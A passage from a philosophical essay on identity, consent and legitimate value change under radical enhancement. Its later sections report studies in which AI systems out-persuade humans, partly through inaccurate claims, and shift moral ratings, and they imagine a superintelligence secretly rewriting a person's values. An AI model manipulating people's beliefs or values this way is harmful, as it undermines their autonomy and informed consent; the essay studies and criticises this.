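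Parfit did argue that the question may have no answer. In his Combined Spectrum, a surgeon could perform any of a range of operations on him, from replacing a few of his cells to replacing all of them, so that the person who wakes up is just like Greta Garbo at thirty. Parfit would survive the smallest operation and not the largest. Yet it is hard to believe that, at some point in the range, replacing one more cell would make the difference between his life and death. He concluded that, in the middle of the range, someone could know every fact about the operation and have nothing further to discover about whether Parfit survived. Stronger and weaker versions of Offer A form a similar range.

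This is awkward for people who look forward to being upgraded. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that transhumanists rely on two incompatible ideas. When they defend brain implants or uploading, they treat a person as a psychological or physical pattern that can continue in new material. But when they explain why they want to become posthuman, they assume that their own survival matters in the ordinary way, which Parfit thought made sense only if identity were more than a pattern. A transhumanist could reply that a pattern is worth caring about. The cellist may be glad that someone will love her daughter and remember the girl's first words, whether or not that person is still the cellist. This reply works only for the parts of the pattern that the upgrade doesn't change.

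### Keeping the thread of a life

Marya Schechtman thinks that counting links misses most of what people want to know. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she separates the question of whether two people are the same person from the question of which actions and traits are truly a given person's own. She answers the second by arguing that a person makes herself who she is by understanding her life as an unfolding story. She doesn't have to write the story down, but she should be able to explain much of what she does when asked. The story also has to fit the facts, so a man who believes he led the French army at Waterloo doesn't thereby acquire Napoleon's past.

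The overnight version of Offer A would badly damage the cellist's story. The next morning she would see the score on her stand and be unable to feel why anyone had spent thirty years on it. She might still give an intelligible account of herself: "I used to live for music, then I had an operation, and now I do mathematics." Religious converts say similar things, and their families don't think the original person has ceased to exist. If the change came in a thousand small steps, she would have time to notice her interest shifting and make sense of each stage, so her story would probably be more coherent. But people are good at inventing reasons for what has happened to them, and after a machine had nudged her every night for three years, she might sincerely explain that mathematics had always been her real vocation.

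David DeGrazia combines a narrative view of identity with a biological one. In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005) he argues that, numerically, each of us is a living human organism. On this view the cellist survives Offer A at either speed as long as her body stays alive, but she wouldn't survive if a machine scanned her brain and ran it as software. DeGrazia thinks that worries about enhancement usually concern narrative identity, and that changing oneself can be authentic if the project is really one's own. So it matters a good deal whether the cellist wants Offer A for her own reasons. But he had in mind fairly modest enhancements, such as a drug that makes a shy person more outgoing, and a person may not be able to author her own story if it involves becoming someone whose thoughts she can't follow.

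### Agar's case against radical enhancement

In *Humanity's End*, Nicholas Agar criticised four advocates of radical enhancement, including Bostrom, and warned that the most dramatic ways of boosting our minds could kill us. He developed the point about identity in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Agar accepts some moderate enhancement, which a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes as raising abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. Radical enhancement greatly exceeds those levels. A gain of 30 IQ points would be moderate for most people, but Offer A is radical.

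John Danaher, who discussed the book in a series for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, distinguishes two things that Agar might mean by a threat to identity. The cellist might cease to exist, or she might survive in a way that has no value for her. The argument is supposed to work for either, and it depends on how people remember their own lives. The brain stores sketches of the past and fills them in using what the person knows and cares about now. Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot, in his last years, that he had been president. Agar suspects that some sketches of his presidency survived, but that Alzheimer's disease had destroyed the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

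Radical enhancement might have a similar effect for the opposite reason. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, and he was proud of it. A vastly stronger future self would find the ride easy and not worth remembering. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, Anaplian comes from a world with sixteenth-century technology and receives enhancements that let her sense radio waves and switch off pain. She cares less and less about who she was. Her people were backward and patriarchal, so she had other reasons to lose interest, but Agar thinks radical enhancement would tend to have this effect anyway. He claims only that it could undermine identity, and that it would be unwise to run the risk.

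The memory argument is weaker than the evaluative one. Adults happily remember learning to tie their shoelaces because it was an achievement at the time, even though it isn't one by adult standards. An upgraded cellist with a better memory might recall every concert in detail but have no sense that the concerts mattered. The original cellist would mind losing that sense.

In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) puts more weight on the loss of value. He cares about Jane Austen because of what he learns about human beings from her novels, and he cares about the distinctively human ways in which he relates to the people close to him. He argues that his own values make it imprudent for him to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee, though he doesn't think that either is worse than a human. He accepts that radical enhancement could be reasonable if the alternative were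 worse, just as someone in a car heading for a cliff should jump out, even at some risk of death. He also doesn't think this particular argument counts against living much longer.

Danaher objected that the change could be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar replied that dementia would be more frightening if it came on overnight, but people have good reason to prevent it even if it takes twenty years. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that small steps make a bad outcome acceptable, but it doesn't show that the outcome of Offer A is bad. Dementia takes away abilities that the patient valued and gives nothing in return, whereas Offer A gives the cellist an understanding that she might have wanted if she could have imagined it.

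### Doesn't growing up do the same?

Bostrom addressed many of these concerns in his 2008 essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, before either of Agar's books appeared. He grants that a life can be better without being better *for* a particular person. Joe Bloggs may agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own, but he gains nothing by becoming Haydn if he must lose every memory, goal and skill that makes him Bloggs. Becoming posthuman seems different to Bostrom because a person could keep those things and add to them.

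Bostrom lists conditions under which the case for survival would be strongest. The process should add abilities without removing old ones, take a long time, and let the person choose each step freely and competently. She should still use her old abilities occasionally and keep her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships. The transformation should also fit her understanding of her own life. Offer A in a thousand chosen steps meets most of these conditions, including the one about old abilities, since the cellist could still play if she felt like it. The overnight version fails several. Both versions do poorly on basic desires because she would lose two of her strongest. Bostrom doesn't think a transformation has to meet every condition, and he says we shouldn't hold technology to a stricter standard than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

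His main argument compares a posthuman upgrade to growing up. An infant becomes an adult with vastly greater mental powers and quite different desires, and loses some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. If identity survives this, it should also survive an upgrade that is no more profound. If identity doesn't survive by some stricter standard, then growing up also ends earlier selves, and we don't regard that as a misfortune. He gives the same reply to Walter Glannon, who argued that nobody should want to live for 200 years because memories and plans couldn't hold such a life together. Small children don't plan decades ahead, and few adults remember being two, but it would be absurd to tell a child that growing up is therefore undesirable.

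The comparison with a toddler growing up shows that losing one's earlier values isn't always a disaster. It is less helpful for the cellist's case, because the cellist has spent decades on commitments that a toddler doesn't have. The toddler also goes through a change that billions of people have been through, among adults who know roughly where it leads. And the people who report that growing up was worth it are all adults, which leaves open whether the change should be judged by a person's earlier values or their later ones.

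Agar thinks that adults have authority over children's choices because they have better rational capacities. This is why parents don't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army, however persuasively the children argue for it. Most children also want to grow up, though Agar admits that this is only contingently true. He says that the judgements of an enhanced future self would have the same authority over adults who expect to undergo radical enhancement, but not over those who don't. This is a problem for the cellist, because whether she expects to be enhanced depends on the decision she is trying to make. Her future self's approval counts in favour of accepting only if she already leans that way. Agar also allows that a child could escape the authority of her adult self just by resolving not to grow up, which seems wrong.

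Bostrom and Agar disagree less than they first appear to. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for Mr Bloggs if his deepest commitment is to a wife who can't bear the idea, or if he has a firm and considered desire to stay as he is. He thinks such cases are special, because most people could keep their promises better with greater abilities. That is true of a promise to finish a book or look after a child, but the cellist can't keep a vow to live in faith once she has stopped believing. Agar thinks radical enhancement would be irrational for the vast majority of people, while Bostrom thinks it could be very good for most. They partly disagree about how many people have commitments like the cellist's, which nobody has counted.

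### Which changes make people say "she isn't herself"?

Several psychologists have asked people without philosophical training what makes someone the same person. Their experiments measure people's judgements about identity, and those judgements could be mistaken. Even if everyone in a survey thought that the cellist had survived Offer A, they could all be wrong.

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported five experiments. In one, participants read about a man who had received a partial brain transplant. Depending on the version, he lost his memories, his ability to recognise objects, his desires, his moral conscience or none of these. Participants were least inclined to call him the same person when he had lost his conscience. In another experiment, participants rated how much a pill that altered a single trait would change who someone was, and they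 gave the highest ratings to pills that altered moral traits.

The same researchers then studied real illnesses in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). They questioned 248 relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Relatives reported the greatest loss of identity in frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour. Changes in moral traits best explained the differences, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. The study is a useful check on the findings from imaginary transplants, though relatives may forgive forgetfulness more easily than cruelty, which could bias their answers. The result doesn't fit well with Agar's emphasis on autobiographical memory. It suggests that the cellist's friends would still see her as the same person after Offer A if she remained kind, even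 if her opinion of Bach changed.

People's judgments also depend on whether the change is for the better or the worse. Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) is named after a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the skull in 1848 and whose friends reportedly found him "no longer Gage". Tobia told some participants about a kind man who became cruel after an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. Both men changed by the same amount, but participants were more willing to say that the one who got worse was a different person. In Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels's *Personal Change and the Continuity of the Self* (2017), people considered changes to themselves. Across five studies, they saw getting worse as more disruptive to their identity than improving, especially if they had expected to improve.

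If so, people can't easily use identity to decide whether Offer A is good, because they judge the change before deciding whether the cellist survived it. Someone who admires mathematics and thinks prayer is a waste of time will see the upgraded cellist as an improved version of the same person, while someone who shares her former faith may see a stranger.

Researchers also dispute what the participants meant. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that such experiments confuse identity with similarity. A woman who says her husband is not the man she married usually still expects him to pay his half of the mortgage. *Enhancement and Identity*, a social psychology chapter, observes that people don't always separate numerical from narrative identity when they reason about enhancement in everyday life, and suggests that a change in what someone is like may lead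 others to see a break in who she is. The experiments are probably better evidence about when people would feel they had lost a friend than about when someone has ceased to exist.

People are also wary of changing traits they think make them who they are. In four studies published as *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people which hypothetical enhancing drugs they would take. The participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. But the preference for less fundamental enhancements disappeared when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be who they really were. So a superintelligence could presumably describe any of the three offers in a way that made the cellist feel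 she would be more herself afterwards.

Refusing wouldn't preserve the cellist as she is, either. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in future. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. The comparison depends on memory, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. But it seems likely that the cellist underestimates how much she will change if she turns everything down, and she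 might still lose her faith at sixty.

### A patient who was competent only when ill

Doctors have already had to decide in which of two mental states a patient could validly choose between them. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutchman with severe Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to stimulate his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The stimulation relieved his physical symptoms but made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, the mania went away and he regained his judgement, but his physical symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed.

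The doctors found no stimulation setting that left him both mobile and free of mania. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, mobile but manic. They judged him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose to have it turned back on and went to live in a psychiatric hospital under a legal order.

His doctors could reasonably settle whose consent counted because he was competent in only one of his two states. The cellist would be competent before Offer A and probably more so afterwards, so the same test wouldn't work for her. The man also knew far more about what he was choosing than she could, because he had already experienced both states and a doctor could switch him between them. Still, his choice shows that a clear-headed person may knowingly give up some of his judgement for something he values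 more, in this case being able to move.

One dramatic case does not show that deep brain stimulation (DBS) commonly gives people new personalities. Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed the literature in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* and found that philosophers had based a large debate on a few case reports. Patients also change because their disease progresses, their doctors alter their medicines, or they have to adjust to suddenly being well.

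### A short wish with a long list of problems

In these medical cases the change of mood was a side effect. Yudkowsky's essay *Changing Emotions* (January 2009) considers what it would take to make such changes deliberately, and concludes that people badly underestimate the difficulty. His example is a man who says he would like to know what it is like to be a woman. The wish is easy to state, but no simple change to his brain would fulfil it.

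Yudkowsky works through what would have to change for a man to become a woman. His brain would need new maps of sensation and movement for the new body, and a judo expert would have to relearn judo or have someone rewrite the skill. That would still leave a man's mind in a woman's body. Yudkowsky then asks what "the female version of himself" refers to, since a twin sister would have been a different person. He thinks rewriting the whole brain overnight would kill the man and replace him with someone else. A gradual change would need a design for every stage in between, and evolution has never selected for half-converted brains that work. Memory is harder still, because the old memories are patterns in circuits that would have changed. To remember the man's past with any sympathy, the new woman might need both sets of circuits running side by side, which no human brain has ever had.

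A reader who described herself as a transgender woman objected in the comments that Yudkowsky treated too much gendered behaviour as wired into the brain at birth. She thought changing gender identity was more like changing religion, in which people come to see themselves differently. Her objection to the example is fair, and it suggests that some wishes are easier to grant than he supposed, because the person wants a smaller change than a new brain. His broader point applies well to Offer A. "Make me far more intelligent" is just as short a wish, and somebody has to decide whether the cellist will still hear a suite as music or as an obvious pattern, and whether she'll be able to recall what it meant to her.

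*Growing Up is Hard*, which Yudkowsky had posted shortly before, explains why the problems multiply. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, and even a slight imbalance of neurotransmitters may cause psychosis. One alteration may go well, but the next has to work in a brain that is already further from anything evolution has tested, and by the sixth, the earlier ones may have used up all the brain's tolerance for change. He also mentions Bostrom's test of asking why evolution hasn't already made an apparently simple improvement. If a drug improves memory by raising the level of a chemical that the brain could easily make more of, there may be a hidden drawback.

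Several readers thought he made the brain sound too fragile. Biological systems tolerate many disturbances, and people sometimes recover remarkably well from brain damage. The hidden drawback may also no longer matter. A bigger brain needs more food and has to fit through the birth canal, but people now have supermarkets and caesarean sections. These replies make modest enhancement look more feasible, but they are much less reassuring about Offer A, which goes far beyond any change seen in injury and recovery.

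Gradual change has its own dangers. If each of a thousand steps has an independent one in a thousand chance of causing lasting damage that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The cellist could check herself between steps, but she would be checking with a mind that the last step had altered. Yudkowsky warned that a person might not notice if her goals shifted only slightly each time, and he wrote in *Changing Emotions* that someone who makes the wrong shift won't want to change back.

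Yudkowsky's preferred solution is help from a wiser, well-designed AI that understands what the person would want. It could alter one part of her brain while adjusting the parts that depend on it, slowly enough not to erase her. Without such help, people would have to experiment on themselves and restore earlier backups when something went wrong. He thought that even deciding what to become requires more maturity than people have now. Much of the difficulty then lies in building the AI. Yudkowsky imagined a clean, modular design that could improve itself with proofs of correctness, but the most capable systems built since then are huge trained networks that their makers only partly understand.

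People may also be wrong about what they are asking a helper to preserve. *Which Parts Are “Me”?*, from October 2008, argues that a person lies entirely within her brain but is only part of what is there. A depressed person can learn to regard the low mood as something her brain is doing, which keeps it from overwhelming her. If the cellist thinks of her gloom this way, Offer B removes something that was never part of her. But the economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the essay, compared a mind to a society in which the ruling coalition claims to speak for everyone. If the cellist's ambition is in charge, she might see her gloom as foreign even though her ambition depends on it to get her back to the practice room.

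Another reader proposed that the cellist take Offer A for a year, with a return to her old mind arranged in advance so that her upgraded self couldn't cancel it. Remembering both lives, she could then decide which to keep. This would answer some of Paul's worries about choosing what one can't imagine, and the Dutch patient had something similar. But her old brain would have to make sense of memories formed by a far more powerful one. She might remember finding a proof beautiful but be unable to follow its first line. And if the upgraded woman begged not to be sent back, someone would have to decide whether to honour the old cellist's instructions, much as the Russian nobleman's wife had to.

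## When is it legitimate to change what someone values?

Since neither the old cellist nor the new one is a neutral judge of the change, we could instead judge how it came about, as people already do with governments. A party that wins a fair election has the right to govern, even if a general who seized power would govern better. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on LessWrong, the researcher Nora Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy to describe changes in people's values. In her sense, a value change is legitimate if it comes about through an acceptable process, whatever the person ends up caring about.

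Ammann's argument concerns AI systems that influence their users. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a short version for a 2023 workshop, asks designers to ensure that such systems neither change values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. For example, a superintelligence that never let the cellist tire of music would protect her present values by preventing her from outgrowing them.

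### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that his friend, who adores the music, hears something he is missing. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts, and eventually hears it too. This is aspiration in Callard's sense. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley uses a video site whose algorithm recommends one clip after another about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

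Something clearly went wrong in Elsa's case, whatever one thinks of jazz. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel, unlike Elsa, determined the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then attacked the abilities she needed to leave. Finley never set out to like jazz, and the site's owner earns money from attention and may have made the site hard to stop using, but Finley could still close the laptop. Ammann leaves this case undecided and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

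One reader thought the cult was a poor example because cults keep very few of their recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker found something similar when she studied the Unification Church for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). About nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops in London didn't join. So human manipulators may be less effective than people assume, though we can infer little from this about what a superintelligence could do.

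The reader also pointed out that people absorb the values of almost any group they join, at first only acting as if they hold them and later holding them sincerely. A young lawyer who starts to care about billing may never have chosen to, and she may not notice until her friends complain. If every legitimate change had to be as deliberate as Daniel's, very few would qualify. Ammann's account is more plausible if legitimacy depends mainly on whether the lawyer could notice the change, think about it and leave the firm.

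### Antidepressants, a bridge and a button for peace

The same reader tried out a simpler rule, that a change is illegitimate if something physically enters the person's head to produce it. This correctly rules out heroin and an iron rod through the skull, but it also rules out antidepressants. Ammann's account handles antidepressants better, because most patients decide for themselves to take them and can usually come off them with a doctor's help.

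Willingness isn't enough if the patient doesn't know what the drug will do. Suppose it cures most people or does nothing, but gives one woman schizophrenia. She didn't choose that outcome, but it seems to matter what her doctor told her. If he explained a small known risk, she has had terrible luck but nobody has wronged her. If he hid the risk, her agreement didn't cover what happened. The cellist hears in advance that Offer A will probably end her interest in music and in her faith, so her agreement covers those losses. It can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, and an operation that makes someone far more intelligent could easily cause some.

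In a weaker version of the Gandhi pill case, each pill makes Gandhi 1% more like a mass murderer, and he gets a million dollars for taking it. He might reasonably take one, since he could save many lives with the money and would still be almost entirely gentle. But he would then mind murder slightly less, so he would be readier to take another. He knows what every pill does, agrees to each one and can stop whenever he likes, yet he may end up as a man the original Gandhi would have refused to become.

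This is a serious difficulty for Ammann because each step seems to meet her conditions. Gandhi could sign a contract that forbids him to go beyond the fifth pill, but he might later ask to be released, like the Russian nobleman. The best response is probably to judge the whole series as well as each step. Before a thousand-step upgrade, the cellist could decide how far she is willing to go in the first year and who else must agree before she goes further. She would lose a little freedom later, but she would know this when she made the arrangement.

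Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle is more dangerous than going on. Brain surgery is similar, since no sensible patient wants to be able to halt it halfway. The reader thought such a change could be acceptable even if it failed Ammann's test, provided the person would endorse it both now and as the wiser version of herself that CEV appeals to. Ammann saw some merit in this, because people sometimes benefit from committing to see something through. But she doubted that there is only one such wiser self, and nobody knows what it would accept. A more practical precaution would be to keep the uninterruptible stages short and make the results reversible, as the Dutch patient's doctors could reverse the effects of his electrodes.

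Ammann admits that her standard has a downside. She would oppose pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless it somehow respected each person's control over their own values. This is hard to accept on behalf of the people who will die in the next war, who didn't consent to that either. But she argues that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. Whoever can build a button for peace can probably build one for obedience, and people made obedient might be just as content with the result.

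### Values implanted overnight

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that whether someone acts freely doesn't depend on the history of her values. On his view, she acts freely if she does what she wants and also wants that desire to move her. An addict who gives in to his craving therefore acts freely if he embraces it, but not if he hates it. Cyr calls this view structuralist because it considers only how the person's mind is arranged when she acts.

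Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his responsibility is concerned. The desire must also fit reasonably well with the rest of his mind, or it isn't really his own. Suppose a superintelligence secretly gives the cellist the ambitions of Offer C while she sleeps and adjusts the rest of her mind to match. She wakes up wanting to carve table legs, approves of wanting it and has no reservations. On Frankfurt's view, the carving is as much her own free action as her playing ever was.

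Mele objects to Frankfurt's view with cases in which manipulators reverse a person's values overnight. In one, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind, and the manipulators replace her values with a ruthless killer's without her consent. The next morning she acts on her new values. Mele thinks she isn't responsible for what she does, although she may meet all of Frankfurt's conditions for responsibility.

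He builds a precise condition out of such cases. A person isn't responsible for an action if all of the following hold:

- for years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing;
- she was responsible for having those values;
- manipulators suddenly and radically transformed them, very recently and without her consent;
- she now either can't bring herself to act differently or could do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave her.

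If the secretly altered cellist had been too devoted to music to have any such wish, she meets all four conditions on her first morning at the lathe.

Mele's condition rules out certain histories for a responsible person, but it doesn't require her to have a history at all. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs and values already in place, and he leaves open whether she could be responsible for the first thing she does. This helps show what is wrong with the secret version of Offer C. If a superintelligence built a contented carver from scratch, she could have exactly the same mind as the altered cellist, but nobody would have lost a lifetime's devotion in order to create her.

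Frankfurt has a good reply to part of this. Nobody chooses the causes that first shape her, and a kind woman may owe her kindness to loving parents. If outside causes made a value less one's own, hardly anyone's values would be their own. Mele can answer that the kind woman helped form her own character, and that the manipulators wiped out her work. That seems right, and it is a reason to blame the manipulators, but it doesn't fully explain which values belong to whom.

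Mele and Frankfurt are discussing responsibility, not legitimacy. Mele's condition applies only to *very recent* manipulation. Ten years later, the carver may have thought about her work, taught apprentices and turned down other jobs, and it would be odd to deny that her carving is now hers. But that would not make what the superintelligence did to her any more legitimate. So Frankfurt could be right about how to treat the altered person even if Ammann is right that nobody should have altered her.

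Mele's wording leaves other gaps as a rule for upgrades. It doesn't apply to a cellist who consents. It also requires the transformation to be sudden, so it doesn't apply to a system that takes three years to change someone. Mele never claimed to cover these cases, but a tactful superintelligence would probably produce them.

### Words and electrodes

Most legal systems punish someone who injects a sleeping stranger with harmless salt water, but they offer much less protection against someone who alters a stranger's mind. In 2014, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination to close this gap. According to *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021), such a right would, for example, forbid a restaurant from slipping an appetite stimulant into its drinks, an online shop from using subliminal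 images, and anyone from secretly adjusting a patient's brain activity through an implanted electrode.

Douglas and Forsberg use two examples to support such a right. In one, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down, so she secretly puts a mild, short-acting antidepressant in his coffee, and his mood lifts for a few hours. In the other, he looks wheezy, so she secretly adds an asthma drug, and he breathes more easily. The physical interference is about the same, but they think giving him the antidepressant wrongs him more seriously, or in a different way. They suggest this is because it interferes with his mind as well as his body. They aren't ultimately convinced that the law should recognise the right. They note that one could also forbid governments to tamper with citizens' minds simply because it usually does more harm than good.

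Any such right needs limits, because people change each other's minds all the time. A good argument may alter someone's outlook far more than the barista's pill, and nobody needs permission to make one. Bublitz and Merkel therefore distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs and electrodes, from indirect ones that reach the mind through the senses. According to a summary of a talk by the philosopher Neil Levy, they hold that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, so the resulting states are less under her control and reflect less of who she is.

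Levy thinks an intervention should be judged only by its effect on the person, however that effect is produced, which he calls the parity principle. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, he reaches a similar conclusion from the claim that minds extend beyond skulls. Someone with a failing memory may rely on a notebook exactly as other people rely on their brains. If the notebook is part of his mind, burning it is like giving him amnesia, so an intervention isn't especially troubling just because it happens inside the head.

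Levy has a point even if notebooks aren't parts of minds. A casino manipulates its customers with lights and sounds as well as free drinks, whereas an antidepressant, which acts directly on the brain, may help a patient weigh her reasons properly for the first time in years. If a superintelligence talked to the cellist every evening and chose each word for its effect on her, it could alter her values as thoroughly as an electrode could, but a law that covered only electrodes wouldn't apply.

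But if the effect is all that matters, Daniel's weeks of listening and a secret implant are morally equivalent whenever they produce the same love of jazz. Douglas avoids this in his later *Protecting Minds* (2026), where he argues for a right against significant changes to one's mind through processes insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. An electrode that makes the cellist love carving would work equally well if carving were worthless, whereas a conversation usually works less well if the arguments are bad, because she can notice that. This seems a better place to draw the line than between interventions inside and outside the skull, though how well it works depends on how good she is at noticing bad arguments.

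### Saying yes to a very good persuader

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well people resist AI systems that try to persuade them. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, for a median of about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers measured the persuader's effect by comparing the ratings with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

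| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The 56 human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for coaching, where they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

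In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to canvassers whose firm had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it had won by making more factual claims in each conversation, about 37 instead of 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

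This last finding is a problem for Douglas's distinction. The participants were responding to what looked like reasons, so the process wasn't like using an electrode. But if false reasons persuade people as well as true ones, the process isn't very sensitive to the real merits of a proposal either.

None of this shows that an AI can change anyone's terminal values. A person who changes her mind about a housing policy after reading a dozen new facts may still want what she wanted before, such as affordable homes, and so may someone who learns what a donation can do for a sick child. The effects also faded. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor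 the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

A permanent upgrade, however, requires consent only once. If a persuader talks the cellist into Offer A on Monday and she has the operation on Tuesday, it doesn't help her that she would have changed her mind by Christmas. The upgraded woman may never feel the doubts that would have returned without the operation. So the experiments are relevant to the cellist's consent, even though they provide little evidence about her values.

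Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied something closer to values themselves. Fifty-three people, mostly young adults at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided morality. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to argue in this direction.

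The experiment shows less than the paper's title suggests. The chatbot argued for a less extreme rating unless the participant's rating was exactly at the midpoint, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the sample is small. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they didn't notice the influence, but that is rather indirect evidence. A person may also judge nepotism less harshly without caring any less about fairness. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) also reports that people's priorities moved towards personal concerns after they used language models, but only temporarily.

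When persuasion changes what someone values, it can be hard to tell whether she has learned something or given in. To distinguish the two in real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, takes it in thoughtfully and feels that the new position authentically represents her values. These are sensible signs for today's users, but a sufficiently skilled persuader could produce the feeling of authenticity along with the new value, much as Offer C could produce the carver's approval of her carving.

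Some invented numbers show what happens to consent as persuaders improve. Suppose that Offer A would be good for half of the people who hear about it and bad for the other half. A plain leaflet persuades 90% of those it would help and 30% of those it would harm. Of the people who agree, the share who benefit is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

so a yes is fairly good evidence that the upgrade suits the person. Now let a brilliant persuader describe the offer, and suppose that 99% of the first group and 95% of the second agree. The share who benefit is now

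0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

which is hardly better than choosing people at random.

Consent matters as evidence, but also because the life is hers and a free person is entitled to make a bad choice. But having to ask hardly restricts a superintelligence that can get nearly anybody to agree. A well-meaning one could limit its influence by answering questions briefly, not arguing for the upgrade, and asking her again after a year. The experiment with the slowed-down AI gives some hope that this would work, though a superintelligence might not need many words to persuade her.

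### Making people better without asking them

Some philosophers think certain changes are too important to depend on consent. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that scientific progress was giving more and more people the means to kill on a mass scale, while human decency had hardly improved. If someone developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, such as a drug that strengthened altruism and a sense of fairness, they thought there would be strong reasons to make it obligatory, like education. A voluntary scheme would fail because the people who most needed the drug would be the least likely to take it.

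Suppose that a billion people could make a deadly virus at home and that one in a hundred million of them, only ten people, would want to. A voluntary programme could attract 99% of the population and achieve nothing if those ten were all in the remaining 1%.

No such drug exists. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin trusted strangers with more money, which raised hopes for moral enhancement. A larger replication by Carolyn Declerck and colleagues in 2020 found no overall effect. More trust also isn't obviously a moral improvement, since swindlers could exploit it.

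In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it is a public health measure and would be better given to people without their knowledge. He thinks a secret programme would do more for liberty, equality and even autonomy than an open one. One possible reason is that an open programme has to track down and punish those who refuse, whereas people who don't know about a secret one can carry on with their plans undisturbed.

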